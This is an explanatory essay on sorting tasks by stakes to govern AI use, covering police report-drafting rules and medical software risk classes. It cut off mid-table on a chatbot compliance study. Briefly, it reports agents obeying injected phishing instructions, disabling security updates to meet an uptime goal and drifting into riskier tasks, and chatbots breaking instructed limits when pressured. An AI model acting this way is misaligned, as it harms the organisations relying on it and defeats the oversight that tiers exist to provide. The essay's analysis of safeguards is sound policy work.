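# Sorting tasks by stakes to decide where AI may be used

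## What it means to sort tasks by stakes

Sorting tasks by stakes is a way for an organisation to decide where to use AI. For each kind of task, someone judges how bad the result could be if the task went wrong. If the harm would be minor, staff may use AI more or less freely. If it could be worse, the organisation forbids AI or requires a person to approve the result. Police departments, security agencies and medical regulators all use some version of this method. Whether it keeps people safe depends on details that vary a good deal between schemes.

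In guidance announced on 1 May 2026 (CISA, 2026), six national cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States recommended a scheme of this kind for AI agents. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as sending email or changing files, over many steps. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, the agencies tell organisations to "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". They add that no agent should get broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems.

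Their reasons concern how agents fail. An agent that reads email can follow malicious instructions that an attacker has put in a phishing message. An agent told to maximise a system's uptime might switch off security updates because they require reboots. Agents can also work faster than people can watch them. Until security practices and testing methods mature, the agencies want organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency. The agencies leave each organisation to work out which of its tasks are low-risk.

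Some American police departments apply a similar rule to a more modest tool. Draft One, from the body-camera maker Axon, transcribes the audio from an officer's camera and uses a language model to turn the transcript into a draft incident report. The officer fills in the placeholders, corrects the text and signs to confirm that it is accurate. Draft One only produces text, which a person files, so it is not an agent. According to Police Magazine's *Axon Introduces AI-Powered, Automated Police Reporting Tool* (2024), the default settings allow drafts only for minor incidents and charges, and exclude felonies and any incident with an arrest. A department can choose a different policy, which the software enforces.

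Oklahoma City kept the restriction. Its police first met the district attorneys of the four counties they cover and a representative of the federal prosecutor, according to the COPS Office (2025), the community policing arm of the US Justice Department. Half of them liked the tool. The others wanted to see how defence lawyers would attack a report written with it in court, and the group advised caution on high-stakes criminal cases. In a story carried by Fortune (2024), Captain Jason Bussert described the resulting rule as "no arrests, no felonies, no violent crimes".

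Soon after that story ran, the department told Fox News that it had paused the programme "to work through all the details with the DA's Office". In January 2025 the COPS Office still described the limit to minor incidents as current practice. In an undated customer story from Axon, Bussert praises Draft One for cutting the time it takes to write a report from an hour and a half or more to about fifteen minutes. So the department seems to have gone back to using the tool, but it's unclear from Axon's account whether it kept the limit.

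Other places set different limits or none. The Independent reported that police in Lafayette, Indiana, and Fort Collins, Colorado, could use Draft One on any kind of case. Police in Boulder, Colorado, began with minor incidents, but their chief told the COPS Office that after district attorneys said they were impressed with the reports, "we decided to use it for everything". Officers went on to use it in a violent domestic case and a sexual assault case. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, quotes a memo from prosecutors in King County, Washington, who refuse every police narrative written with AI assistance, however minor the incident.

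The use of AI in police reports is still unsettled. ABC 10 News' *Police departments are turning to AI for help writing up their reports* (2026) describes a small but growing number of departments in Michigan that use it. Grigg's *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* (2026) reports that the prosecutor's office in Maricopa County, Arizona, emailed police agencies in November 2026 about disclosing AI in written narratives.

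### The parts of a scheme

The stakes of a task are the harm that could result from doing it wrong, including how severe the harm is, how many people it affects and whether it can be undone. Risk also includes how likely the error is. The six agencies combine stakes with likelihood when they ask organisations to classify an agent's actions "by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility". Keeping likelihood separate helps because people often have a fair idea of how much harm a mistake would do long before they know how often a new tool will make one.

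A tier is a group of tasks that an organisation rates as having similar stakes and puts under the same rule about AI use. Oklahoma City had two tiers, one where officers could use Draft One and one where they could not. A boundary is the test for which of two tiers a task belongs to, or for whether the scheme covers the task.

Rules that sound alike can sort the same task differently. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, allows Draft One only where there is no criminal charge, according to EFF. If an officer cites a shoplifter and sends them home, there is a charge but nobody goes to jail, so the report would seem to qualify for an AI draft in Oklahoma City but not in Palm Beach County. Both rules use a stand-in for stakes, an arrest or a charge, that an officer can see at the time and a computer can check.

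A task is upstream if someone later uses its output in another task or decision, and a decision is downstream if it relies on the output of earlier tasks. Writing a police report is a clear example of an upstream task. Detectives in Boulder have used AI-drafted reports for follow-ups and interviews, and prosecutors may use a report to justify charges or present it in court.

### What a tier decides

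"Allowing AI on low-stakes tasks" can mean different rules, though people talk about it as if it were one. A task's tier can determine three separate things, and schemes that look similar often use tiers to determine different ones.

The most obvious is permission, meaning whether anyone may use AI on the task at all. Oklahoma City's rule was purely of this kind.

The tier can also determine how much review the output needs. Draft One's own review step is the same for every tier, since the officer has to edit and sign every report, whether it concerns a lost bicycle or an assault. EFF found that the software keeps no copy of the original draft, so it is hard to tell how much officers edit. The six agencies want several agents to agree before a moderate-stakes action, and want a person to approve a high-stakes action as well. They also say that the system's designers or operators, not the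 agent, should decide when an action needs human approval.

This approval requirement is a little at odds with the advice to use agents only for low-risk tasks, because organisations that followed that advice strictly would have no high-stakes actions to approve. The most natural reading is that the agencies rate a task separately from the steps within it. Tidying up a server, for example, may be low-risk as a whole but include a step that can't be undone, such as deleting records. On that reading, an agent may be given the task but needs approval for that step.

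Finally, an organisation decides what evidence it wants before allowing AI in a tier. Police departments have been informal about this. In Boulder, the district attorneys' good opinion was enough for AI to be allowed for every type of report. Medical regulators are much stricter, and generally ask a manufacturer for more proof the more harm its product could do.

A scheme can be strict on one of these and lax on the others. A police department might ban AI from felony reports but never check the minor ones, or it might allow AI for all reports and audit them heavily. According to the COPS Office, Boulder plans something close to the second approach, with monthly audits that compare reports against camera footage.

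### The case for tiering

The best reason to sort tasks by stakes is probably that careful review is scarce. Suppose a police department files 1,000 reports a week, 50 of them serious, and its supervisors have 50 hours to check them. If they treat all reports alike, each gets three minutes. If they spend one minute on each of the 950 minor reports, each serious one gets 41 minutes, which gives them time to watch the camera footage in cases where a mistake might put someone in prison.

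The same reasoning works more generally. Let *p* be the chance that a task contains an error, *s* the harm if the error goes uncorrected, and *c(t)* the share of errors that a reviewer catches in *t* minutes. The expected harm from all the work is then the sum, over every task, of

*p* × *s* × (1 − *c(t)*)

A reviewer with a fixed number of minutes should move time from one task to another as long as doing so lowers this sum. If early minutes of review catch more errors than later ones, the reviewer should stop moving time when one more minute would prevent the same amount of harm on every task that gets any review. Where error rates are similar and errors are about equally easy to spot, tasks with a larger *s* should get more minutes, and giving every task equal time is best only if the stakes are equal.

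Uniform caution also gives up benefits for very little added safety. Axon says Draft One saves each officer roughly an hour of paperwork a day, and a sergeant in Fort Collins reported an 82% fall in time spent on reports. Such savings matter to departments that struggle to staff basic functions, like those in Daily Press' *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers’ reports* (2026). These figures come from a vendor and an enthusiastic customer, and others dispute them. EFF describes the research on time savings as mixed. Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026) relays complaints from Lafayette officers who tested a simpler Axon form-filling tool, one of whom said that a 30-second form now took three minutes. But tiering makes sense even if the savings are small. King County's blanket refusal gives up all of them, while a department could keep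 most of them by using AI only for minor reports, which Axon says are the overwhelming majority.

Starting with low-stakes tasks also lets people discover a new tool's unexpected mistakes where they do little harm. In Heber City, Utah, report-writing software picked up the sound of *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background, and its draft had an officer turning into a frog. The sergeant said this was how the department learned the importance of correcting the drafts. Oklahoma City's police found that a draft had left out everything said by a person who spoke no English. An officer who was there can fix that in a minor report, but in a murder case the missing words might be crucial. Paul Mauro, a former New York police inspector who broadly favours the technology, told Fox News for similar reasons that departments should start with smaller property crimes and misdemeanours. The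 six agencies likewise advise starting with low-risk tasks and widening an agent's access step by step.

When a technology is new, nobody has a good estimate of *p*. A department that confines AI to tasks with a small *s* limits its losses without needing one. If the tool turns out to be ten times less reliable than the vendor promised, the department will have many bad reports about minor incidents, which is unpleasant but recoverable. Few other safety measures work without any knowledge of how good the AI is, and this may be why cautious institutions choose tiering first.

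### What the case assumes

The argument is a good one if the quantities in the sum behave as it supposes. That takes four assumptions.

1. People can rate stakes in advance. Somebody has to know *s* before the work begins, because the rating determines who or what does the work and how closely anyone checks it. The rating also has to stay correct. Many of the AI-drafted reports that EFF obtained from Palm Beach County concerned mental health calls and domestic disputes. The county's rule treats the absence of a charge as a sign that such a report is low-stakes, and it has to go on being low-stakes after the officer has filed it.

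2. The boundary holds in use. The tasks that get one minute of review must really be the ones with a small *s*. That means staff in a hurry do not choose the category with the lighter rule, makers do not describe their products so as to land in it, and agents do not wander out of it halfway through a job. The six agencies had the last of these in mind when they asked for mechanisms to stop an agent with approval for low-risk tasks from moving on to riskier ones by itself.

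3. Errors stay in the tier where they occur. The sum charges each error with the harm of its own task and nothing more. If a downstream decision relies on the output, the true cost may be larger. The agencies' own guidance includes a scenario in which an attacker who compromises a low-risk tool ends up approving payments.

4. The safeguards on the top tier work. Where *s* is large, *c(t)* has to be large as well, so a person who approves an agent's action must be able to tell a bad action from a good one. Where the safeguard is a ban, people have to obey it. They also have to do the work at least as well by themselves as they would have done with the AI, since a ban hands the task back to them.

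Medical software is the best-documented test of these assumptions. Regulators have sorted it into risk classes for decades, and they keep public records of the products they cleared, later recalls, and the injuries that users and manufacturers reported.

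## How medical software is rated by risk

The law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosis, treatment or another medical purpose. This includes a program that looks for tumours in scans, but normally not a clinic's appointment calendar. Regulators rate each piece of medical device software by the harm a wrong output could do.

The best-known rating method comes from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators from around the world. IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device* (2014), which specialists call N12 after its document number, covers programs, such as phone apps or software on a hospital server, that do their medical job without being part of medical hardware. The forum offered N12 as a shared vocabulary with no legal force, and European officials have since built on it.

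### Two questions and a table

The forum began with a long list of things that affect patient safety, including how fragile the patient is, how much the user relies on the output, whether the user could spot a mistake, and how good the clinical evidence is. It reduced these to two factors that a maker can state in advance when describing what the product is for.

One factor is the patient's condition. A condition is critical if accurate or timely diagnosis or treatment is vital to avoid death, long-term disability or another serious decline. It is serious if accuracy matters for avoiding unnecessary procedures, such as a biopsy, or timely treatment matters for avoiding irreversible harm, but the case is not normally urgent. A non-serious condition progresses slowly and predictably and needs only minor treatment.

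These definitions also depend partly on whether a person could catch an error. In a critical condition, time pressure may stop the user from reflecting on the output, while in a serious one the user normally has time to notice a bad recommendation. For a similar reason, the forum treats a serious condition as critical if lay people use the software without professional support.

The other factor is how much the output matters to the decision about care. Software counts as treating or diagnosing if someone will act on its output immediately or soon, or if it delivers therapy through a connected device. It counts as driving clinical management if it guides the next test or treatment, for example by sorting patients by urgency, detecting early signs of disease or helping a doctor reach a diagnosis. It counts as informing clinical management if its output will not lead to action soon, for example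 when it lists treatment options or gathers a patient's records.

The two answers together give a category from I, for low impact, to IV, for very high impact.

| Role of the software | Critical condition | Serious condition | Non-serious condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats or diagnoses | IV | III | II |
| Drives clinical management | III | II | I |
| Informs clinical management | II | I | I |

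One of the forum's examples is a program that analyzes the brain scans of people who have just had a stroke and distinguishes a blocked vessel from a bleeding one. Doctors use the result to decide whether to give a clot-dissolving drug, which could be disastrous for a patient with a bleed. The program belongs in category IV because the condition is critical and the software is used to diagnose it.

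Suppose a cardiology clinic uses a program to rank referrals for irregular heartbeat by urgency. The forum rates a similar program that helps diagnose irregular heartbeat as software for a serious condition. Triage counts as driving care, so the clinic's program goes in category II.

A program that summarises the treatment options for irregular heartbeat only informs care and belongs in category I. If it summarised the options for acute stroke, it would be in category II, still two categories below the program that reads the scans, even though a doctor might consult both programs about the same drug for the same patient.

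If each answer is scored from 1 to 3, the category in the table is the sum of the scores minus two, with a minimum of I. One step down in the seriousness of the patient's condition therefore offsets one step up in the software's influence. This is convenient, but the forum gives no evidence that the two steps correspond to the same amount of harm.

### The maker's statement decides

The maker states the condition and the role of the output in what the forum calls a definition statement, which also lists the product's core functions. The condition and the role determine the category, and the list of core functions helps the maker judge whether later changes call for a new rating. The statement is a structured version of the product's intended use, which is the maker's own account of what the product is for.

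If a statement covers several conditions, the highest category applies, so a maker can't lower the category of a dangerous use by adding trivial ones. A maker can, however, lower it by writing a narrower statement. One of the forum's examples is a program that analyses the structure of a skin lesion and diagnoses whether it is malignant, which is in category IV. Another program, which takes pictures and tracks the lesion's growth to supplement what a clinician already knows, is in category III. Their stated uses differ, but a hurried clinician might rely on either program in much the same way.

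Regulators have a good reason to rely on the maker's statement of intended use: they have to decide before the product goes on sale, when there is no use to observe. The statement also limits how the maker can market the product, since regulators can act against a company that promotes it for other purposes. But this makes the boundary depend on what the maker intends, and people may use the product in other ways.

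The forum also decided that software keeps its own category when a hospital connects it to other devices or uses it as a module in a larger system. For example, a program that takes a patient's carbon dioxide readings from a ventilator and sends them to a central record is in category I. It would stay in category I even if another program later used those readings to recommend a change in treatment.

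This is practical because the maker of a component can't foresee every system someone will plug it into. It also builds in the assumption that errors stay in the tier where they occur. EU law is stricter in one respect, because software that drives or influences a hardware device takes at least that device's class.

N12's categories don't account for the number of people affected, apart from some attention to threats to public health such as epidemics. Its introduction notes that software can spread in many copies outside the maker's control, but a program used for ten patients gets the same category as it would if used for ten million, when a single bug could harm far more people.

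### What the 2025 document adds

In January 2025, IMDRF published *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk*, or N81, which supplements N12 without replacing it and also covers software inside hardware devices. The forum asks makers to describe the patients, users, setting, inputs and outputs, and how the product will change over time, and then to work out from this what could go wrong. It treats two otherwise identical products as distinct devices if their makers intend them for different contexts.

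N81 draws attention to indirect harm. A faulty pacemaker can injure a patient directly, but software usually does harm through what someone does with its output. For example, a program might misread a scan, leading a doctor to withhold a drug the patient needs. To judge how bad an error could be, a maker has to consider who will act on the output in the clinic.

The forum also names the degree of autonomy as a distinct source of risk. This is useful because N12's "treat or diagnose" group includes both software that gives a doctor a diagnosis to act on and software that delivers therapy by itself through a connected device. The two products could get the same category under N12, even though a doctor has a chance to object only in the first case.

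N81 draws its risk principles from ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. The standard defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. A maker first estimates the risk of each hazard, then adds safeguards where necessary and estimates the risk that remains. Rating a product before counting its safeguards prevents a maker from getting a low rating because of a warning label or review step that turns out not to work.

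The probability of failure is hard to estimate for software. Engineers can measure how fast an artificial hip wears out, but a bug causes a failure every time its triggering conditions arise, and often nobody knows the bug is there or how common those conditions are. IEC 62304, a standard for developing medical software that N81 lists among its references, therefore requires makers to set the probability of software failure to 1 when they choose a safety class. According to its explanatory notes, this is because experts have no agreed statistical method for estimating it. Makers may count safeguards outside the software, such as a hardware cut-off, but not those inside it.

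Assuming failure sets *p*, the chance of an error, to 1 in the previous section's sum for expected harm. Ignoring safeguards sets *c(t)*, the share of errors caught, to 0. Only the harm *s* remains, so the rating depends on stakes alone.

The drawback is that a carefully tested program and a sloppy one get the same rating. That is reasonable if the rating decides how much evidence the maker must supply, because the evidence will tell them apart. It is harder to defend if the rating decides whether a program may be used, since a ban on the top tier excludes the good program along with the bad one.

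The problem of unknown probability applies only partly to machine-learning software, because its maker can count how often it misreads scans in a test set. But the error rate may differ at a hospital with other scanners or patients, so a measured rate justifies adjusting the estimate, but the rate still needs to be monitored.

### How law turns ratings into duties

Congress created three classes of medical device in the United States in 1976. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies general controls to all three, such as rules on manufacturing, labelling and reporting injuries. Class I devices need only these controls. Class II devices must also meet special controls, such as performance tests, and for most of them the maker has to show the FDA that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. Class III devices generally need premarket approval, which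 requires the maker to prove with its own evidence that the device is safe and effective.

The American classes depend on which controls would give reasonable assurance that a device is safe and effective. A device's class therefore depends on how well regulators understand it as well as how much harm it could do. A new type of device is put in class III by default, but if its risk is low or moderate, the maker can ask the FDA to put it in class I or II.

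The FDA used this route in 2018 to put ContaCT, a Viz.AI program that checks brain scans for signs of a blocked large vessel and alerts a specialist, in class II. In N12's table, triage in a critical condition is category III, the second highest of four. Some decision support for clinicians falls outside the American classes because Congress exempted it from the definition of a device.

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) describes the EU's four risk classes, which run from class I (low risk) through IIa and IIb to class III (high risk). A maker of class I software certifies its own product, while a maker of anything higher has to pay a notified body, an independent organisation that checks devices before sale. The Commission counted 51 such bodies for medical devices at the end of 2025.

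Above that step, the class also affects how often the notified body samples the technical documentation and how often the maker reports to the authorities, according to *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software* (2026), a position paper from COCIR, the trade association for medical imaging and health IT companies. Class III devices also need a clinical investigation, with some exceptions.

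Rule 11 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which took effect in May 2021, assigns most independent software to its class. Its present wording works as follows:

- Software that provides "information which is used to take decisions with diagnosis or therapeutic purposes" is in class IIa.
- If those decisions may cause death or an irreversible decline in someone's health, the software is in class III.
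- If they may cause a serious decline or a surgical intervention, it is in class IIb.
- Software for monitoring physiological processes is in class IIa, or in class IIb if it monitors vital signs whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger.
- "All other software is classified as class I."

Critics such as COCIR commonly complain that Rule 11 leaves very little room for class I. A program must have a medical purpose to count as a device, and most medical purposes involve diagnosing, treating or monitoring someone, which the rule puts in higher classes. Official EU guidance from 2019 supports the complaint, since it maps Rule 11 onto N12's table and puts all nine cells in class IIa or higher.

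The 2019 guidance did leave in class I an app that helps people conceive by calculating their fertile days. An app for contraception falls under a different rule and goes in class IIb, even if it does much the same calculation. Relying on intended use works well here, because a wrong date could delay conception by a month for one user and lead to an unwanted pregnancy for another.

If class I is nearly empty, Europe loses much of the benefit of having tiers. Notified bodies spend scarce time reviewing apps that could do little harm, and makers pay for the reviews. The Commission argues that excessive requirements may lead companies, especially small ones, to withdraw or delay products, which can also hurt patients.

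Not everyone in the trade accepts the complaints, as the title of Medtech Insight's *Criticisms About EU MDR’s Rule 11 For Software Classification Are ‘Unfounded’* shows. But the article reports that a consultant got about 500 requests in one month for a guide to the rule, so many companies evidently find it hard to apply.

### The proposed new Rule 11

On 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed a replacement. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory affairs, Commission official Al Khayat said the aim was to match the class to the clinical risk, avoid high classes for software with limited effect on patients, and follow the forum's table.

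The new rule would make class I the default. Class III would cover software for critical situations "with a risk of causing death or an irreversible deterioration" of someone's health. Class IIb would cover software for serious situations with a risk of serious deterioration or surgery, and software that drives care in critical situations. Class IIa would cover software for non-serious situations, software that drives care in serious situations, and software that informs care in critical or serious ones.

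Al Khayat said it was "very complicated to take a matrix and try to turn it into words", and the draft shows the difficulty. It puts software for non-serious situations in class IIa, apparently whatever the software's role. That would include software that only informs care in those situations, which should be the safest kind. COCIR reads the draft this way and concludes that class I would be impossible to reach.

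The Commission may have meant the words about non-serious situations to apply only to software that treats or diagnoses. The table below uses that more generous reading.

| Condition and role of the software | N12 category | Class in the 2019 EU guidance | Class under the proposal, read generously |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical, treats or diagnoses | IV | III | III |
| Critical, drives care | III | IIb | IIb |
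| Critical, informs care | II | IIa | IIa |
| Serious, treats or diagnoses | III | IIb | IIb |
| Serious, drives care | II | IIa | IIa |
| Serious, informs care | I | IIa | IIa |
| Non-serious, treats or diagnoses | II | IIa | IIa |
| Non-serious, drives care | I | IIa | I |
| Non-serious, informs care | I | IIa | I |

Even on this reading, only two of the nine cells change. The summary of treatment options for irregular heartbeat, which N12 puts in its lowest category, would still need a notified body.

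COCIR also objects to the terms "inform" and "drive" because their definitions overlap. N12's examples lend this objection some support. In one, a program receives data from elderly patients' wearable sensors, detects a racing heart or signs of a respiratory infection, and tells their caregivers. The forum puts the program in category I, as software that only informs, but the forum's definition of driving care includes identifying early signs of disease.

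Under the current rule this vagueness does limited harm, since software of both kinds usually goes to a notified body anyway. Under the new rule it could determine whether a product gets any independent review. COCIR points out that makers would be free to describe their software as "informing" care, and that similar products could end up in different classes because their makers described them differently. COCIR is the makers' own trade association, which makes its warning more credible than the same warning from a critic of the industry.

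The phrase "risk of causing" is also unclear. It could refer to the software's output, the disease or the whole chain of events. A stroke carries a risk of death whatever the software does. If that is the relevant risk, even a summary of stroke treatments might count as class III, because a product is given the highest class that fits it.

COCIR would drop the distinction between informing and driving, and instead ask whether a health professional oversees the output. Without oversight, software would be in class III for critical situations and class IIb for serious ones. With oversight, it would be in class IIa for both. All software for non-serious situations would be in class I.

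This approach counts a doctor's review as a safeguard before anyone has shown that it works, although it is easier to check whether a doctor reviews a result than whether the result "drives" a decision. The program that reads stroke scans would fall from class III to class IIa because a doctor looks at its answer before acting, even if the doctor nearly always agrees with it. COCIR's paper says that authorities can ask whether oversight is clinically meaningful, but its draft rule requires only "healthcare professional oversight".

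Inspection companies worry about the reform for different reasons. TÜV-Verband, the association of German inspection companies, warned in *Medizinprodukte*, a statement of 8 December 2026, that fewer independent checks and weaker safety requirements for AI would leave gaps. It would prefer lighter and cheaper checks for makers with a proven record of quality. Both associations have money at stake, since COCIR's members pay for reviews and some of TÜV-Verband's members sell them.

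The EU has not yet settled the matter. National health ministers approved their common position on the wider reform on 8 December 2026, according to Sigmalive's *Συμβούλιο Υγείας ΕΕ* (2026). RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the European Parliament's health committee has approved a version that largely keeps the Commission's proposal. The full Parliament was due to vote in December, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026). Parliament and the ministers then have to agree on one text, and the present Rule 11 applies until a new law takes effect.

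### What a coarse grid loses

Some problems come from using a grid at all, so better wording would not solve them. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox described them in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), a study of tables that rate risks by combining a probability band with a severity band.

A simple risk grid might split probability and severity, each measured from 0 to 1, into two bands at 0.5. A risk is "low" if both numbers are below 0.5, "high" if both are above it, and "medium" otherwise. A risk with probability 0.49 and severity 0.49 is rated low, with an expected harm of about 0.24. A risk with probability 0.51 and severity 0.10 is rated medium, with an expected harm of about 0.05. Anyone who follows the grid will give more attention to the second risk, though the first has nearly five times the expected harm.

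Cox showed that a grid can go wrong systematically, not just by chance near a boundary, when the worse outcomes are also the rarer ones, as they often are. Suppose that for every risk the probability and the severity add up to 0.75. Any risk that the grid rates low then has both numbers between 0.25 and 0.5, so their product is more than 0.125. Any risk that it rates medium has one number of 0.25 or less, and a product of at most 0.125. Every "low" risk is therefore larger than every "medium" one, so picking the larger risk at random would be more accurate than using the grid.

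Cox also found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously rank less than a tenth of randomly chosen pairs of risks. Many of the other pairs get the same rating even when one risk is far larger.

N12 isn't quite a risk matrix in Cox's sense, since neither of its questions is about probability. Setting the probability of failure to 1 would also rank the two risks in the first example correctly, with the risk of severity 0.49 ranked higher. But it would ignore real differences in how often things fail.

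Still, N12 sorts two quantities into a few bands and trades one off against the other, so it can produce similar reversals. The forum puts a program that plays sounds to treat tinnitus, a ringing in the ears, in category III. It puts a program that calculates insulin doses for people with diabetes in category II, because the program only aids treatment and the condition is not normally time-critical. Yet too much insulin can kill, and it's hard to see how the wrong sound could. Treating unsupported use by laypeople as critical wouldn't help, because if patients used both programs by themselves, both would move up one category and stay in the same order.

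More bands would reduce these mistakes only if makers could reliably answer finer questions, and they already struggle with "inform" and "drive". An easier check is to take a few tasks from each tier and compare, in plain terms, what would happen if each went wrong. If a low-tier task looks worse than a high-tier one, someone should move it.

Organisations that use only two tiers need this check even more. Oklahoma City's rule for police reports barred AI from drafting a report on a shoplifting arrest but allowed it to draft one on a mental health call that ended without an arrest, although an error in the mental health report might well do more harm.

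## Which medical software escapes review, and why

Risk classes apply only to software that counts as a medical device. The maker of any other software doesn't have to give the FDA evidence before selling it or report injuries afterward. Under Europe's Rule 11, most software that informs medical decisions counts as a device and must go to an outside reviewer, but American law exempts much of it.

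Clinical decision support software, which gives health professionals information or recommendations about a patient's care, is the hardest to classify. In December 2016 Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which removed some of this software from the definition of a device. A program is excluded only if it meets all four criteria in the law. The FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains how the agency interprets these criteria and gives dozens of examples.

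### The four criteria

| To escape, the software must | Example that can escape | Example that is a device |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests or sensors | Suggests follow-up options based on a radiologist's written report of low bone density | Lists possible diagnoses based on how an abnormality looks in an image |
| 2. Work from medical information about the patient, or from sources such as guidelines and published studies | Matches a patient's diagnosis to current guidelines for influenza or high blood pressure | Proposes a diagnosis for a radiology report from information that nobody can trace to accepted sources |
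| 3. Support a health professional's decision or recommend options | Gives a doctor a ranked list of glaucoma treatments | Tells a patient with diabetes how much insulin to take |
| 4. Let the professional independently review the basis for the recommendation | Ranks chemotherapy drugs, supplies the full studies and explains the ranking | Ranks depression treatments without supplying the full studies or showing which ones best match the patient |

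Under criterion 1, software may use a conclusion someone else has drawn from a scan or sensor but may not read the scan or sensor itself. The FDA admits that this distinction is a continuum. One blood glucose result from a laboratory is medical information, while the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern. Vital signs taken at separate visits don't normally form a pattern, but five successive heartbeat intervals from a portable heart monitor do.

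Software fails criterion 3 if it advises patients or their carers, however good the advice, or if it gives a professional a specific directive. Criterion 4 is mostly about disclosure. The cancer and depression programs in the table do nearly the same job, but the depression program is a device because its maker doesn't show enough of the reasoning.

None of the four criteria depends on how bad a mistake would be. A program that ranks chemotherapy drugs can escape review, while one that analyzes the sound of a cough to diagnose bronchitis or a sinus infection counts as a device. In terms of the first section's sum for expected harm, the exemption depends on *c(t)*, the share of errors a reviewer catches, and very little on *s*, the harm from an uncorrected error. Congress in effect assumed that professionals who can see the software's reasoning will catch its mistakes.

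The law still limits the exemption when the stakes are high. Software that meets the legal criteria for class III can't use it. The health secretary can also bring a type of software back under device law if it would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences, but only after a period for public comment.

The maker is the first to judge whether its product meets the four criteria. If it decides that the product does, it can start selling without asking the FDA, though the agency will give an opinion if asked. Criterion 4 concerns what the maker intends users to be able to do, and the maker doesn't have to prove that they do it. At a public briefing in March 2026, recorded in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), Aneesh Deoras of the agency's device centre said it had no specific recommendations on which usability tests would show that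 a product meets the criterion. The agency may ask for such tests if it has doubts about a product, but it can only do so for products it knows about.

### What changed in January 2026

In its previous guidance, from September 2022, the FDA interpreted criterion 3 strictly. It counted software as a device if the software gave a doctor a single answer instead of a list of options, or gave a risk score for a particular disease. An industry group, the CDS Coalition, petitioned the agency to withdraw that guidance in February 2023. According to Health Law Advisor, a law firm's blog, the FDA rejected the petition in January 2025 and defended its position, then loosened some of the same rules a year later.

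Under the new guidance, issued on 6 January 2026, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce its device rules against software that makes a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other three criteria. The agency calls this enforcement discretion, and the software is still legally a device. The lawyers Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the result for makers is the same as an exemption, except that the agency can change its mind.

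One of the FDA's examples is a program that predicts a patient's risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. Another assigns each patient with chronic low back pain to a single course of care, such as conservative treatment or referral to a surgeon. A third recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics.

Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* warns that many people have read the guidance as permission for software to give any single answer. In its view, the FDA still expects a list of all the appropriate options and merely accepts that some lists have one item. That is the better reading of the text, but it lets software makers judge when only one option is appropriate. The antibiotic example shows how loosely they could judge this, since doctors can often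 choose among several suitable drugs.

The FDA also relaxed what makers should disclose under criterion 4. Makers can now summarise their general approach at a level of detail that suits the user, and should avoid information overload. This is partly sensible, because a busy doctor won't read forty pages on how a model was built. But the exemption relies on the doctor's review, and a shorter summary gives them less to review.

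### Whether urgent software can escape

Under criterion 3 of the 2022 guidance, exempt software also could not be meant to support time-critical decisions. The 2026 guidance drops that condition, and readers disagree about what this means. Health Law Advisor lists it among the changes that loosen the rules. Hardian Health says many people now wrongly think urgent software can escape review. Gonzalez and Newberger think the change makes no practical difference.

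The guidance mostly supports the last two. Under criterion 4, the FDA says software for "a critical, time-sensitive task or decision" does not qualify, because the professional probably won't have time to review its reasoning. For 11 of the 32 examples of device software, the FDA gives time-critical decisions as part of the reason. Four of those would be devices anyway because they analyse signals or patterns. The other seven include an alarm for sepsis or stroke, a program that predicts which heart failure patients will need hospital care, and one that indicates whether to move a stroke patient to a major centre.

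The FDA probably had a good reason to move the urgency test from criterion 3 to criterion 4. A program that gives a single recommendation fails criterion 3, but the FDA now excuses that failure if the program meets the other criteria. If urgency counted only under criterion 3, the FDA might have seemed to excuse it too. Under criterion 4, the FDA does not excuse urgency.

The category's boundary is still unclear. A program that predicts heart trouble in the next 24 hours is a device, according to the guidance, but Deoras said at the briefing that not every warning of harm within 24 hours would fail criterion 4. Alerts can qualify if the user has enough time to consider the basis for them, and use in acute care doesn't by itself determine whether they qualify. So the maker of a hospital risk score could argue that nurses have an hour to look into each warning, but the FDA has not said whether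 an hour is enough.

Gary Weissman, a physician and researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, raised a more basic objection in an interview with Penn LDI, the university's health economics institute. The FDA assumes that clinicians can't adequately review advice in an emergency, but nobody has clearly defined a time-critical emergency or what it takes to understand the basis for a recommendation. The 2026 guidance, issued after the interview, doesn't define either one.

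### Chatbots that drift across the boundary

Even a clear boundary fails if people use a product for something its maker says it isn't for. General chatbots are the obvious example, since users can ask them anything.

In *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025) tested whether two chatbots would limit themselves to output exempt from review when told to. The details here come from their 2024 preprint, *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*. They used the May 2024 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3. They began each conversation by telling the model that it was a decision support tool in a doctor's office, that the FDA had not authorised it, and that it must therefore not give a specific diagnosis or treatment directive, especially in an emergency.

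The researchers next asked for advice on preventive care, then on an emergency such as cardiac arrest, sepsis or an opioid overdose. Finally, they posed as a desperate, overwhelmed intern begging the model for help. They ran five scenarios five times each, which gave 25 answers per model to each kind of request.

| Request | GPT-4 answers that broke the rule | Llama 3 answers that broke the rule |
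|---|---|---|
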